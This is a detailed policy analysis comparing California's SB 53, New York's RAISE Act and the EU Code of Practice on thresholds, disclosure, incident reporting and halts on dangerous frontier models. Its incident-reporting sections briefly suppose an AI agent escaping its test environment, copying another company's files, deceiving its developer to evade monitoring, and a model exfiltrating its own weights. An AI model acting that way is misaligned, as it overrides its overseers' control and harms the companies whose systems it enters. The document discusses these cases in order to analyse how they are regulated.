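The July bill would have required developers to disclose when a model had crossed one of the developer's own thresholds. It counted a first crossing as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt and the company had no plans to release the model. Under the final law, disclosure depends on the summaries of assessment results. If a new model had crossed a threshold, a summary that left this out might well be misleading, so the public would probably find out when the model was released.

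The delay could last months. Suppose a developer finds in March that a model has crossed its biological threshold, uses the model internally over the summer and releases it in October. Under the July text, the Attorney General would have known by early April. Under the final law, the Office of Emergency Services would get a confidential summary at the next quarterly date if the developer had assessed the risk from internal use. The public might learn of the finding in October. If the company never released the model, the public might never find out.

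The July bill also required the developer to state "the actions the large developer will take if each threshold is attained", which is the "then" of an if-then framework. The final version requires the developer to describe how it applies mitigations based on its assessments, which lets it decide case by case. Over the same two months, the legislature made it clearer that developers must keep their commitments but stopped requiring them to commit to specific actions.

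The final text still requires every framework to address thresholds and the link between test results and safeguards. It also covers the review of safeguards before extensive internal use, which the July text did not. Because companies must "comply with" their frameworks, these provisions give the state something to enforce against a company that has written a definite policy.

### The votes

The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May 2025. The Assembly passed an amended version by 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the changes by 29 to 8 the next day (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

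The unanimous vote is weaker evidence of support for if-then laws than it looks. It took place before the Working Group published its report, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses attributes the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and incidents to later amendments in the Assembly. In July, the bill's official subject line still listed only CalCompute (a proposed public computing cluster), foundation models and whistleblowers.

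The September votes are the ones that measure support for the framework duties. The Senate result was almost the same as the 30 to 9 vote for SB 1047's final text a year earlier. Support rose in the Assembly, where SB 1047 had received only 48 votes. Both majorities for SB 53 were big enough to override a veto, but Newsom signed the bill.

### What the law does not contain

SB 53 doesn't set a capability threshold or give any agency the power to set one. The Department of Technology can recommend that the legislature use capabilities to decide which developers the law covers. Adopting that recommendation would change who has to write a framework, but it would not set the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

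The law doesn't require an independent audit either. The July amendments would have required one every year from 2030 to check whether the developer had substantially complied with its policy. The auditor would also have had to identify any passage too unclear for the auditor to judge compliance, which would have discouraged vague frameworks. The committee chose 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the requirement had been removed by September. Developers now decide whether to use outside evaluators, and large developers must disclose the extent of the evaluators' involvement.

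The state also cannot use SB 53 to stop a release. The law has no equivalent of SB 1047's release ban or injunctions, and its penalties apply after a violation. If a company's framework allows it to release a model that has crossed a threshold, the release is lawful as long as the company meets its other duties. If the framework forbids the release and the company goes ahead anyway, the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, but only after the model is released.

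## What does New York's RAISE Act require, and what was removed before it became final?

From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require the largest developers to publish and follow an if-then framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours and register with a new state office. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of disaster, much as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature replace it. The replacement, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the ban and is much closer to SB 53.

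### The bill that the legislature passed

AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the June text. Its main test for a "frontier model" was more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, the same as SB 1047's initial test. The bill also covered models that cost more than $5 million in computing and were made by "knowledge distillation", which means training a small model on a large one or its output so that it acquires similar abilities.

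The duties fell on a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. Anyone who had trained a full-size frontier model had already spent that much, so the total made a difference only for developers that distilled models. A start-up that distilled another company's model for $6 million would have had no duties, while the company that built the original would have had to take the same precautions with a $6 million distilled version as with the large model.

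Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to put in place a written "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to describe:

- protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm if the developer carried them out;
- cybersecurity measures, including against sophisticated attackers;
- in detail, the tests for whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, and whether someone could raise that risk by misusing or modifying it or combining it with other software.

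The safety protocol also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of it and keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. "Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention.

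Section 1421(2) contained the conditional halt. A large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so "would create an ...". As in SB 1047, the ban also covered the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer also had to put appropriate safeguards in place to prevent such a risk. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction to enforce either duty.

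New York's legislators had therefore kept SB 1047's strongest clause but few of its supporting provisions. The June bill had no independent auditor, shutdown requirement, signed yearly statement or expert board. It also did not list the factors a court should weigh in deciding whether a risk was unreasonable, whereas SB 1047 had listed factors for judging reasonable care. The state would have had to rely on the protocol, incident reports and the developer's test records to discover that a deployment was unlawful.

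Unlike the final law, the June bill also did not mention capability thresholds, and it required developers to "implement" their protocols but not explicitly to comply with them. The lack of an explicit compliance duty mattered less than it would have in California, because New York could have challenged a dangerous deployment directly, even if the developer's protocol allowed it.

### How Hochul signed one law to get another

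New York's governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot edit it. By tradition, lawmakers send her a bill only when she asks for it, so she can wait until the end of the year to request a controversial one, according to the lobbying firm MultiState. In the meantime, she can negotiate changes with the legislature, sign the original bill, and have the legislature pass the changes in the new year. New Yorkers call the second bill a "chapter amendment" because each signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws.

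Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. According to the law firm Davis Polk, she approved it on the condition that the legislature formally pass the amendments they had agreed on. This required some trust, because she could not take back her signature, and the June text would have remained law if the legislature had failed to pass them.

The governor's approval message, which Berman and Oberfield (2025) quote, objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The objection was fair for the deployment bar, which left "unreasonable" undefined, but the amendments removed the bar instead of making it more specific.

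Hochul opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, and lawmakers won only a handful of changes to strengthen it, according to City & State New York (2025). Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the original bill, introduced the replacement on 8 January 2026. The new bill repeals the entire June article and replaces it with a new one (New York State Senate, 2026).

Because of the delay between the two signatures, New York seems to have had a ban on dangerous deployments, on paper, for about a week, though everyone involved expected it to be removed. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, which the law firm Alston & Bird gives as 19 March 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws, lists the text as in force from that day. Eight days later, Hochul signed the replacement, which moved the effective date to January 2027.

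### What the rewrite changed

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in computing cost | No separate rule |
| Developer's document | Protocol, which it must "implement" | Framework, which it must "implement" and "comply with" |
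| Capability thresholds | Not mentioned | Framework must cover them |
| Safeguards | Appropriate to prevent an unreasonable risk | Those in the developer's own framework |
| Deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| The developer's internal use | Counts as deployment | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Court order to stop a violation | Available to the Attorney General | Not provided for in the act |

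The change from cost to revenue favours young companies. The June bill would have imposed all its duties on a start-up that had spent $150 million on training and sold almost nothing. Under the final law, that start-up has to publish a basic report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a framework. But because the final law has no minimum training cost, a model no longer falls outside the law just because computing has become cheaper. The law also counts the computation a developer uses for fine-tuning and other later training.

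Removing the distillation rule probably matters more. A small model trained on the output of a large one can have similar abilities at a fraction of the cost. Unless its own training uses more than 10^26 operations, the small model now appears to fall outside the law, even if a large frontier developer made it.

The final act no longer prohibits deploying a model on the basis of how dangerous it is. The closest remaining requirement is that developers comply with their own frameworks. As in California, that duty gives the state no ground to object to a release that the framework permits. The rewrite therefore added capability thresholds to New York's law but removed the deployment prohibition, the only consequence that developers could not write for themselves.

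### "In detail"

New York's framework must cover the same ten matters as California's, and the two laws list them in almost the same words. California asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" them, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

The wording of New York's law gives its Attorney General an argument that California's Attorney General lacks. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks as identical, and a court might agree. But a framework's only passage on thresholds could be a sentence promising to assess dangerous capabilities "using appropriate methods". That sentence arguably describes an approach, but it hardly describes in detail how the company handles anything, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large frontier developer that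 fails to publish a "compliant" document.

Even on the stricter reading, the state could only demand a fuller description. A company could explain that when a model crosses its biological threshold, a committee of named executives meets within a week, reviews the test results and decides what to do. This detailed description would commit the company to holding the meeting, but not to any particular safeguard.

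### Faster reports of fewer incidents

The RAISE Act requires all frontier developers, large or not, to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. California allows 15 days. Both states set a 24-hour limit for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The June bill had the same 72-hour limit but a much broader definition of an incident. It covered theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, unauthorised use, and a model acting without a user's request. An event counted only if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. The final law adopted California's definition, under which most kinds of incident require death, injury or a catastrophe.

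For example, suppose an AI agent leaves its test environment and copies files from another company's servers, and the developer notices and shuts it down. Under the June text, the developer would probably have had to report this to the state within three days. The final text would require a report only if the agent had deceived the developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

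As in California, large frontier developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, and the public cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer proposes another schedule, which in New York the state must approve. Officials may share the summaries and incident reports with other agencies and must consider passing them to the Attorney General.

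Unlike SB 53, the act has no whistleblower protections. An employee who learns of an unreported incident has to rely on other laws for protection.

### The new office and its powers

The final law assigns oversight to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office receives developers' reports, reviews the incidents in them, and from 2028 must publish a yearly account of those incidents without naming companies. Hochul has named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT.

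Section 1429 lets the office adopt rules to implement the act and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes. New York's office could plausibly require developers to report within days whenever a model crosses one of their own thresholds, a requirement that California's legislature removed from SB 53 in 2025. It could also specify how much detail a framework needs.

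The office probably cannot set safety standards. The section authorises rules that implement the act, and the act does not limit how dangerous a model may be. If the office set its own capability threshold and prohibited the release of models above it, a developer could argue that the rule did not implement any part of the act.

Large frontier developers pay for the office's work in "pro rata shares". The act doesn't specify whether the department should divide the cost by revenue, by number of models or in some other way. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report that may not be reliable on this point, puts the implementation budget at $10.4 million. If five companies split that equally, each would pay about $2 million.

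### A prohibition set off by a missing form

Section 1428 is the only part of the final law that can bar a company from building or running a model. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. On its face, this is broader than the June bar because it also covers development.

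The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact, but contains little about safety. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, along with recent former owners, while a publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or the information changes materially. The office may ask for further information, but the act doesn't empower it to reject a statement because a model is dangerous.

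Section 1428 does not prohibit a company from releasing a model that it finds could help an amateur make a biological weapon, if the company has filed its statement, paid its share and written a framework that permits release with safeguards it considers adequate. But a company with a harmless model may be breaking the law every day it operates the model in New York if a new investor has bought 6% of the firm and the company hasn't updated its statement.

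The penalty under Section 1428 is $1,000 for each day without a proper filing, after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid share. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The Attorney General might also be able to treat a missing statement as a failure to submit a required document, which carries a much larger penalty. Section 1428 has the form of a conditional halt, but it isn't evidence that New York's politicians accepted a halt triggered by danger.

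### Preparations for January 2027

The state began building the office well before the deadline, but it was still small in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, deputy director for the RAISE Act (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, staff from elsewhere in the department were already working on the law, and more full-time employees were due to join.

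DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act and other AI safety laws, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that she was still hiring for it. Hochul also launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The Attorney General could learn from these reviews where a framework is too vague, but a company does not need approval from the centre or the office before relying on its framework.

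The department has issued guidance that sets the deadline for quarterly summaries at 30 days after the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The department does not appear to have proposed or finalized any regulations, and that guide, which covers events up to late November, mentions none. Large developers must register by 1 January. Officials have said that the state may act against those that don't, but a spokesperson declined to explain how, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

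## What does the EU Code of Practice require, and how binding is it?

The European Union regulates the most capable AI models through the AI Act, a 2024 law that binds every company offering such a model in the EU. A company can choose to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that it complies with the Act. The Code's safety chapter is far more specific than the Act. It also commits signatories not to go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable, a commitment that neither SB 53 nor New York's final law includes.

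### The duties that bind every provider

Articles 51 to 56 of the Act cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The heaviest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks that arise from the abilities of the most advanced models and could seriously harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has such abilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations.

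A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than its size suggests. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models, the provider can make this argument in the notice it must send the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end on the day it tells the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the day the model crossed the threshold, so a company takes a risk if it waits for an answer before starting to comply.

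The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts, if the model's abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Neither state has a comparable power. The Commission could use its power on a small model distilled from a large one, a type of model that New York's final law probably doesn't cover. The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold.

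Once the Act treats a model as a systemic risk, its provider has four main duties. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware that holds it. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

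These duties are general. They include no capability thresholds and no express ban on releasing a dangerous model, and the Code supplies both.

### What a signature changes

A company that doesn't follow the Code must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets its duties. The choice mostly affects how closely the European Commission will examine the company. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Other providers must report their measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

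The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that refuse to sign it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape what people expect of AI developers worldwide.

A signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and existing signatories can decide whether to sign an updated version. But the AI Act's duties still apply after a company withdraws. A company that left the Code to release a risky model would still have to persuade the Commission that it had mitigated the risks, and it would have drawn attention to itself by leaving.

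Following the Code doesn't prove that a company has obeyed the law either, since the chapter's first objective states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Suppose a signatory completes every step and files its report on time, but officials find that anyone can get its model to explain how to culture a pathogen. The Commission could still conclude that the company had failed in its duty under the Act to mitigate systemic risks.

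### From framework to report

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Only the third concerns systemic risk. It contains ten commitments, most of which form a procedure that a company follows for each model (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

The company must first write its Safety and Security Framework, finishing within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office the full text within five business days of approving it, so the regulator will have the document at least about a week before launch.

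The framework must describe the company's risk tiers and outline the safeguards it would need once a model reached each tier. California's legislature removed a similar requirement from SB 53 in the summer of 2025. The framework must also forecast when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached, which neither state requires. The company must also disclose whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed. METR (2025) has published a sample framework drawn mainly from the chapter, with sections for companies to fill in.

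Next, the company identifies the systemic risks that the model poses. It must always consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, such as personalised deception aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

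The developer must also look for other risks, for example to privacy, critical infrastructure or democratic processes, and write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm. The Code's list of risks is broader than what the two state laws count as catastrophic risk. Unlike California's definition, its wording on cyberattacks covers a model that makes attacks much easier for criminals who direct each step themselves.

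The company then analyses each risk by collecting outside evidence, such as incident records and expert interviews, testing the model, and estimating how likely and severe the harm would be. The testers have to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. They need suitable access to the model, including, where appropriate, to a version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues give 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests.

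After analysing the risks, the company decides whether they are acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Safeguards against misuse must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. On security, a signatory must be able to keep out non-state attackers, which the chapter defines as roughly ten experienced professionals who start with no access to the company and spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The company must add any other attackers it expects, but the fixed minimum does not include the intelligence services of large states.

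The last document is a Model Report for the AI Office. It must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test so that officials can judge the results. The report is due by the day the model is released. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full version up to 15 business days later, provided it sends the justification without delay. Companies normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

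The Code's public disclosure requirements are weaker than those in the California and New York laws. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may not see much of them. Both states require large developers to publish their frameworks, though they allow redactions.

Throughout a model's life, the company also reports serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Breaches include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. California and New York count such a theft as a serious incident only if someone is hurt.

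### Measure 4.1: which risks are acceptable?

Measure 4.1 covers the "if" part of a signatory's if-then framework. For each of the four listed risks, the company must define "systemic risk tiers", the Code's version of capability thresholds. It can use other criteria for any additional risks where tiers aren't suitable. The tiers must meet three conditions.

A company must define its risk tiers by what the model can do. It may add other measures, such as the model's tendency to behave in certain ways or an estimate of the risk, but it can't rely on the model's size or number of users alone.

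The Code also requires risk tiers to be measurable. A tier that begins when a model "poses a severe threat" would probably not qualify, but one that begins when the model doubles the rate at which amateurs complete a set of laboratory tasks could.

At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that a company always has a further threshold to watch for. OpenAI has already placed Astra at Critical, the higher of its two levels. A signatory whose framework for the EU used only those two levels would have to add a third for such a model. The Code doesn't specify how far away the next tier can be, so a company could choose one that no model is likely to reach for years. But the AI Office would see which tier the company chose and when it expects its models to reach it.

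A model that reaches a tier can still pose an acceptable risk. The company must decide whether it does, given its tests and safeguards, and must justify how its use of the tiers ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The chapter never defines "acceptable". Its glossary describes acceptance criteria only as the criteria that signatories put in their frameworks and use to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

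The company must then leave a safety margin. Suppose it considers its safeguards sufficient if a model completes fewer than 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 55%. The model passes on the raw score, but a skilled attacker might get more out of it than the testers did, new tools might improve it after release, and users might find a way around the safeguards. If these uncertainties could plausibly add ten points, the company should treat the risk as unacceptable until it has stronger safeguards. Karnofsky's buffer has the same purpose, though the Code's margin must also allow for safeguards that fail. The Code sets no minimum size for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk".

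Words like "appropriate" give companies less room than they might seem to. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk. The framework must also be "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond the best practice that companies currently accept. A signatory therefore can't defend a weak framework just by pointing out that its competitors' are equally weak. Unlike a developer in California, a signatory has to defend the content of its framework to a regulator.

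### Measure 4.2: when must a company stop?

Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or signatories can foresee that they soon will be, signatories must reduce them before proceeding. They must withhold the model from the market, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary, and must also strengthen the safeguards and repeat the whole assessment.

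This is a conditional halt, and as written it is broader than SB 1047's. The Californian bill exempted training and evaluation, but Measure 4.2 covers development and the company's internal use of a model. Taken literally, the halt on development would be hard to follow, because the usual way to make a model safer is to train it further. The measure presumably allows work on safeguards, since it requires the company to improve them, but it doesn't specify which kinds of training must stop.

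The biggest limitation is that the company decides whether the condition applies. A developer that judges its model's risks acceptable, using criteria it wrote, has no duty under Measure 4.2 to stop. If the AI Office disagrees, it can challenge the criteria in the framework or the reasoning in the Model Report. For instance, it can argue that a biological risk tier defined by the model's ability to guide a complete novice leaves out the help the model gives trained biologists. It could base this on the Code's description of biological risk, which includes significantly increasing the harm an attacker could do.

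Officials may have little time to raise such an objection before release. They will have the framework, but the company can submit its report on the model on launch day or afterwards, and it doesn't need anyone's approval to release the model. The AI Office can learn of problems earlier by talking to the company during development.

### What changed between the third draft and the final text

The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the working groups that drafted the Code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for the group on technical safeguards. The drafters worked through three drafts and hundreds of written comments. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes the Code as at the centre of heated discussions. The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the final text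 came out on 10 July.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, March 2025) proposed 16 safety commitments. The final chapter has ten, but part of the reduction is reorganisation. For example, the draft had a separate commitment to assess risks throughout a model's life, and the final text includes this duty in the commitment on frameworks.

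The draft already required companies to adopt a framework and to decide whether each risk was acceptable. According to Lexis+, a legal information service, a draft from before the May deadline asked companies to separate their risk tiers into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The final text requires companies to have tiers and explain how they use them, but not to label any tier unacceptable. That label would have given outsiders a clearer line to check. Without it, a company can plan to continue past every tier if it can justify its safeguards.

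Outside evaluation was more controversial. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that industry bodies criticised the "burdensome" external risk assessments in the third draft. The final chapter still requires independent outsiders to test the model in addition to the company's own staff, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside tests if its model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the chapter appeared. It can also skip them if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

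The second exception addresses a real shortage of evaluators, which commenters had raised with California's Working Group. It also gives companies a reason not to search hard for evaluators, though the extra uncertainty should count against a model that no outsider has tested.

The list of risks also drew objections, including from Hugging Face, which complained in *EU AI Act* (2025), published days after the third draft, that the drafters had chosen to "enshrine two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk". The final chapter still has a fixed list, which includes the two risks hardest to measure, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Wider concerns, such as discrimination and the environment, appear as examples for companies to draw on when they look for further risks. A company has to set criteria for those only if it concludes that its model poses them.

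### Who signed, and who did not

The European Commission confirmed its approval of the Code on 1 August 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *General-purpose AI Obligations Under the EU AI Act Kick in* (2025). The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies, and the safety chapter may matter little to them because it is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

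Meta refused to sign the Code. The Act still applies to any model it offers in the EU, and it has to demonstrate compliance by other means. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is also not on the list of signatories.

xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Its choice suggests that the promise to hold back a dangerous model was not what put it off the rest of the Code. The promise may have been fairly cheap to make, since xAI writes its own criteria, can withdraw its signature, and would have had to satisfy the Act's safety duties anyway. But SB 1047's ban on release also targeted unacceptable risk, and companies fought that bill. They have been more willing to accept a halt when they make the first judgement themselves.

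### What the Commission can do

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties, including through fines, since 2 August 2026.

The Commission can demand documents and information from a provider under Article 91 of the AI Act, and can evaluate a model under Article 92. Its strongest power is in Article 93, under which it may, where "necessary and appropriate", request that a provider mitigate a risk, restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply with such a request.

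Under Article 93, the Commission can request mitigation only after an evaluation of the model raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The article sets no such condition for restricting or recalling a model, although these are harsher measures. A provider could argue in court that these measures require at least as much evidence, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

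The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission requests anything. If the provider offers commitments to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. For example, a company might promise to limit its model's most advanced cyber abilities to vetted users. Once the Commission made that promise binding, the company could no longer drop it by rewriting its framework.

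The Commission's power to stop a model and the signatories' own commitment overlap, but they differ in several ways:

| | Measure 4.2 of the Code | Article 93 of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Signatories | Every provider of a general-purpose model |
| Who decides | The company | The Commission |
| Condition for stopping | Systemic risk is unacceptable under the company's criteria | Restriction, withdrawal or recall is "necessary and appropriate" |
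| Release and sale | Yes | Yes |
| Development | Yes | No express power to halt it |
| Internal use | Yes | Only where it counts as placing the model on the market |

The last row depends on the Commission's guidelines, which treat a model as on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The Commission might therefore have authority over a model that runs a company's customer service but not one that only helps its researchers. If the Act applies to an internally used model and an evaluation has raised serious concern, the Commission could request safeguards against the model's risks.

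Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company that released one model in June 2025 and its successor that September therefore has two more years for the older model than for the newer one. The delay matters less for models that companies have since replaced, but people may still be running older open models on their own computers. Recalling those models would do little, because a provider can stop distributing the weights but can't retrieve downloaded copies.

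## If a model crosses a danger threshold, what must its developer do under each law?

Suppose an AI company with $20 billion in yearly revenue spends $500 million on computing to train a new model, which it plans to release in April. Its published framework bars the release of any model that can break into a defended company network without human help until the company has a working filter that blocks requests for attacks and a working identity check on customers who want the model's full cyber abilities. In March, tests show that the new model can carry out such a break-in. The identity check is ready, but the filter still misses too many requests.

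A developer whose model crosses a danger threshold before its safeguards are complete can finish the safeguards, hold the model back, rewrite its framework, or violate the framework and pay the penalty. This comparison of the five texts assumes that all of them apply to the developer and that it has signed the EU Code.

| | Must it disclose the test result? | Must it hold the model back? | Who judges? | Maximum penalty |
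|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | To the Attorney General, within 30 days of first using or releasing the model | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable or its own protocol requires it | The company, then a court | 10% of the model's training cost, then 30%, but only after harm or an imminent threat; also a court order and damages |
| SB 53 | In a public summary, on release | Only because its framework requires it | The company, then a court | $1 million per violation |
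| RAISE Act as passed | No, but it must keep the test records | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | The company, then a court | $10 million, then $30 million; also a court order |
| RAISE Act as final | In a public summary, on release | Only because its framework requires it | The company, then a court | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code and AI Act | To the AI Office, normally by the day of release | Yes, unless it determines that the risks are acceptable | The company, then the Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; also restriction or recall |

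The example assumes that the company admits what its tests found. Its framework gives it a reason not to, because crossing a threshold triggers burdensome requirements. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this incentive as one of its reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. In California or New York, an Attorney General who disagreed with a company's reading of its tests would have to prove in court that the model had crossed the threshold as the company defined it.

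### Does a break-in at one company count?

The bans on use and release in SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE bill applied only to threats of disaster, so the state would have had to connect the hacking of company networks to harm on that scale. SB 1047 covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health in the state. A clothing chain's network would not qualify, though a hospital group's might. The bill's clause on models that commit serious crimes with limited human oversight fits the example better, because this model attacks unaided, but the Attorney General would still have had to show an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

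New York's June bill, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), set the harm threshold at $1 billion in damage, or 100 deaths or serious injuries. Harm that another person inflicted counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented the harm. The company in the example would struggle to deny the last point, because its own framework names the safeguards it left out.

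The two final state laws seem to require a company to follow its framework whatever the likely damage. But the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a framework as protocols for managing "catastrophic risks", which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company could argue that a promise about ordinary break-ins is therefore voluntary, even if it appears in the same document. A court might well reject that argument if the company had listed its threshold for break-ins among its catastrophic ones. The company could avoid the dispute by labelling some promises as voluntary from the start.

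The EU Code raises fewer of these difficulties. It requires every signatory to assess four risks, one of which is large-scale cyberattack, and it sets no monetary threshold for that risk.

### Finish the safeguards

All five texts leave this option open, and none sets a deadline. They differ on how good the safeguards must be. Under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, the company only has to use the safeguards it named. If its framework requires "a filter" without stating how many attacks it must catch, the company could switch on the unfinished one in April and truthfully report that it had followed the framework.

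SB 1047 would have required a developer to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place, and the June RAISE bill required safeguards appropriate to prevent an unreasonable risk. A court could have found a leaky filter inadequate under either bill. A signatory to the EU Code needs a filter that withstands deliberate attempts to get around it, and must repeat its risk assessment after adding the filter.

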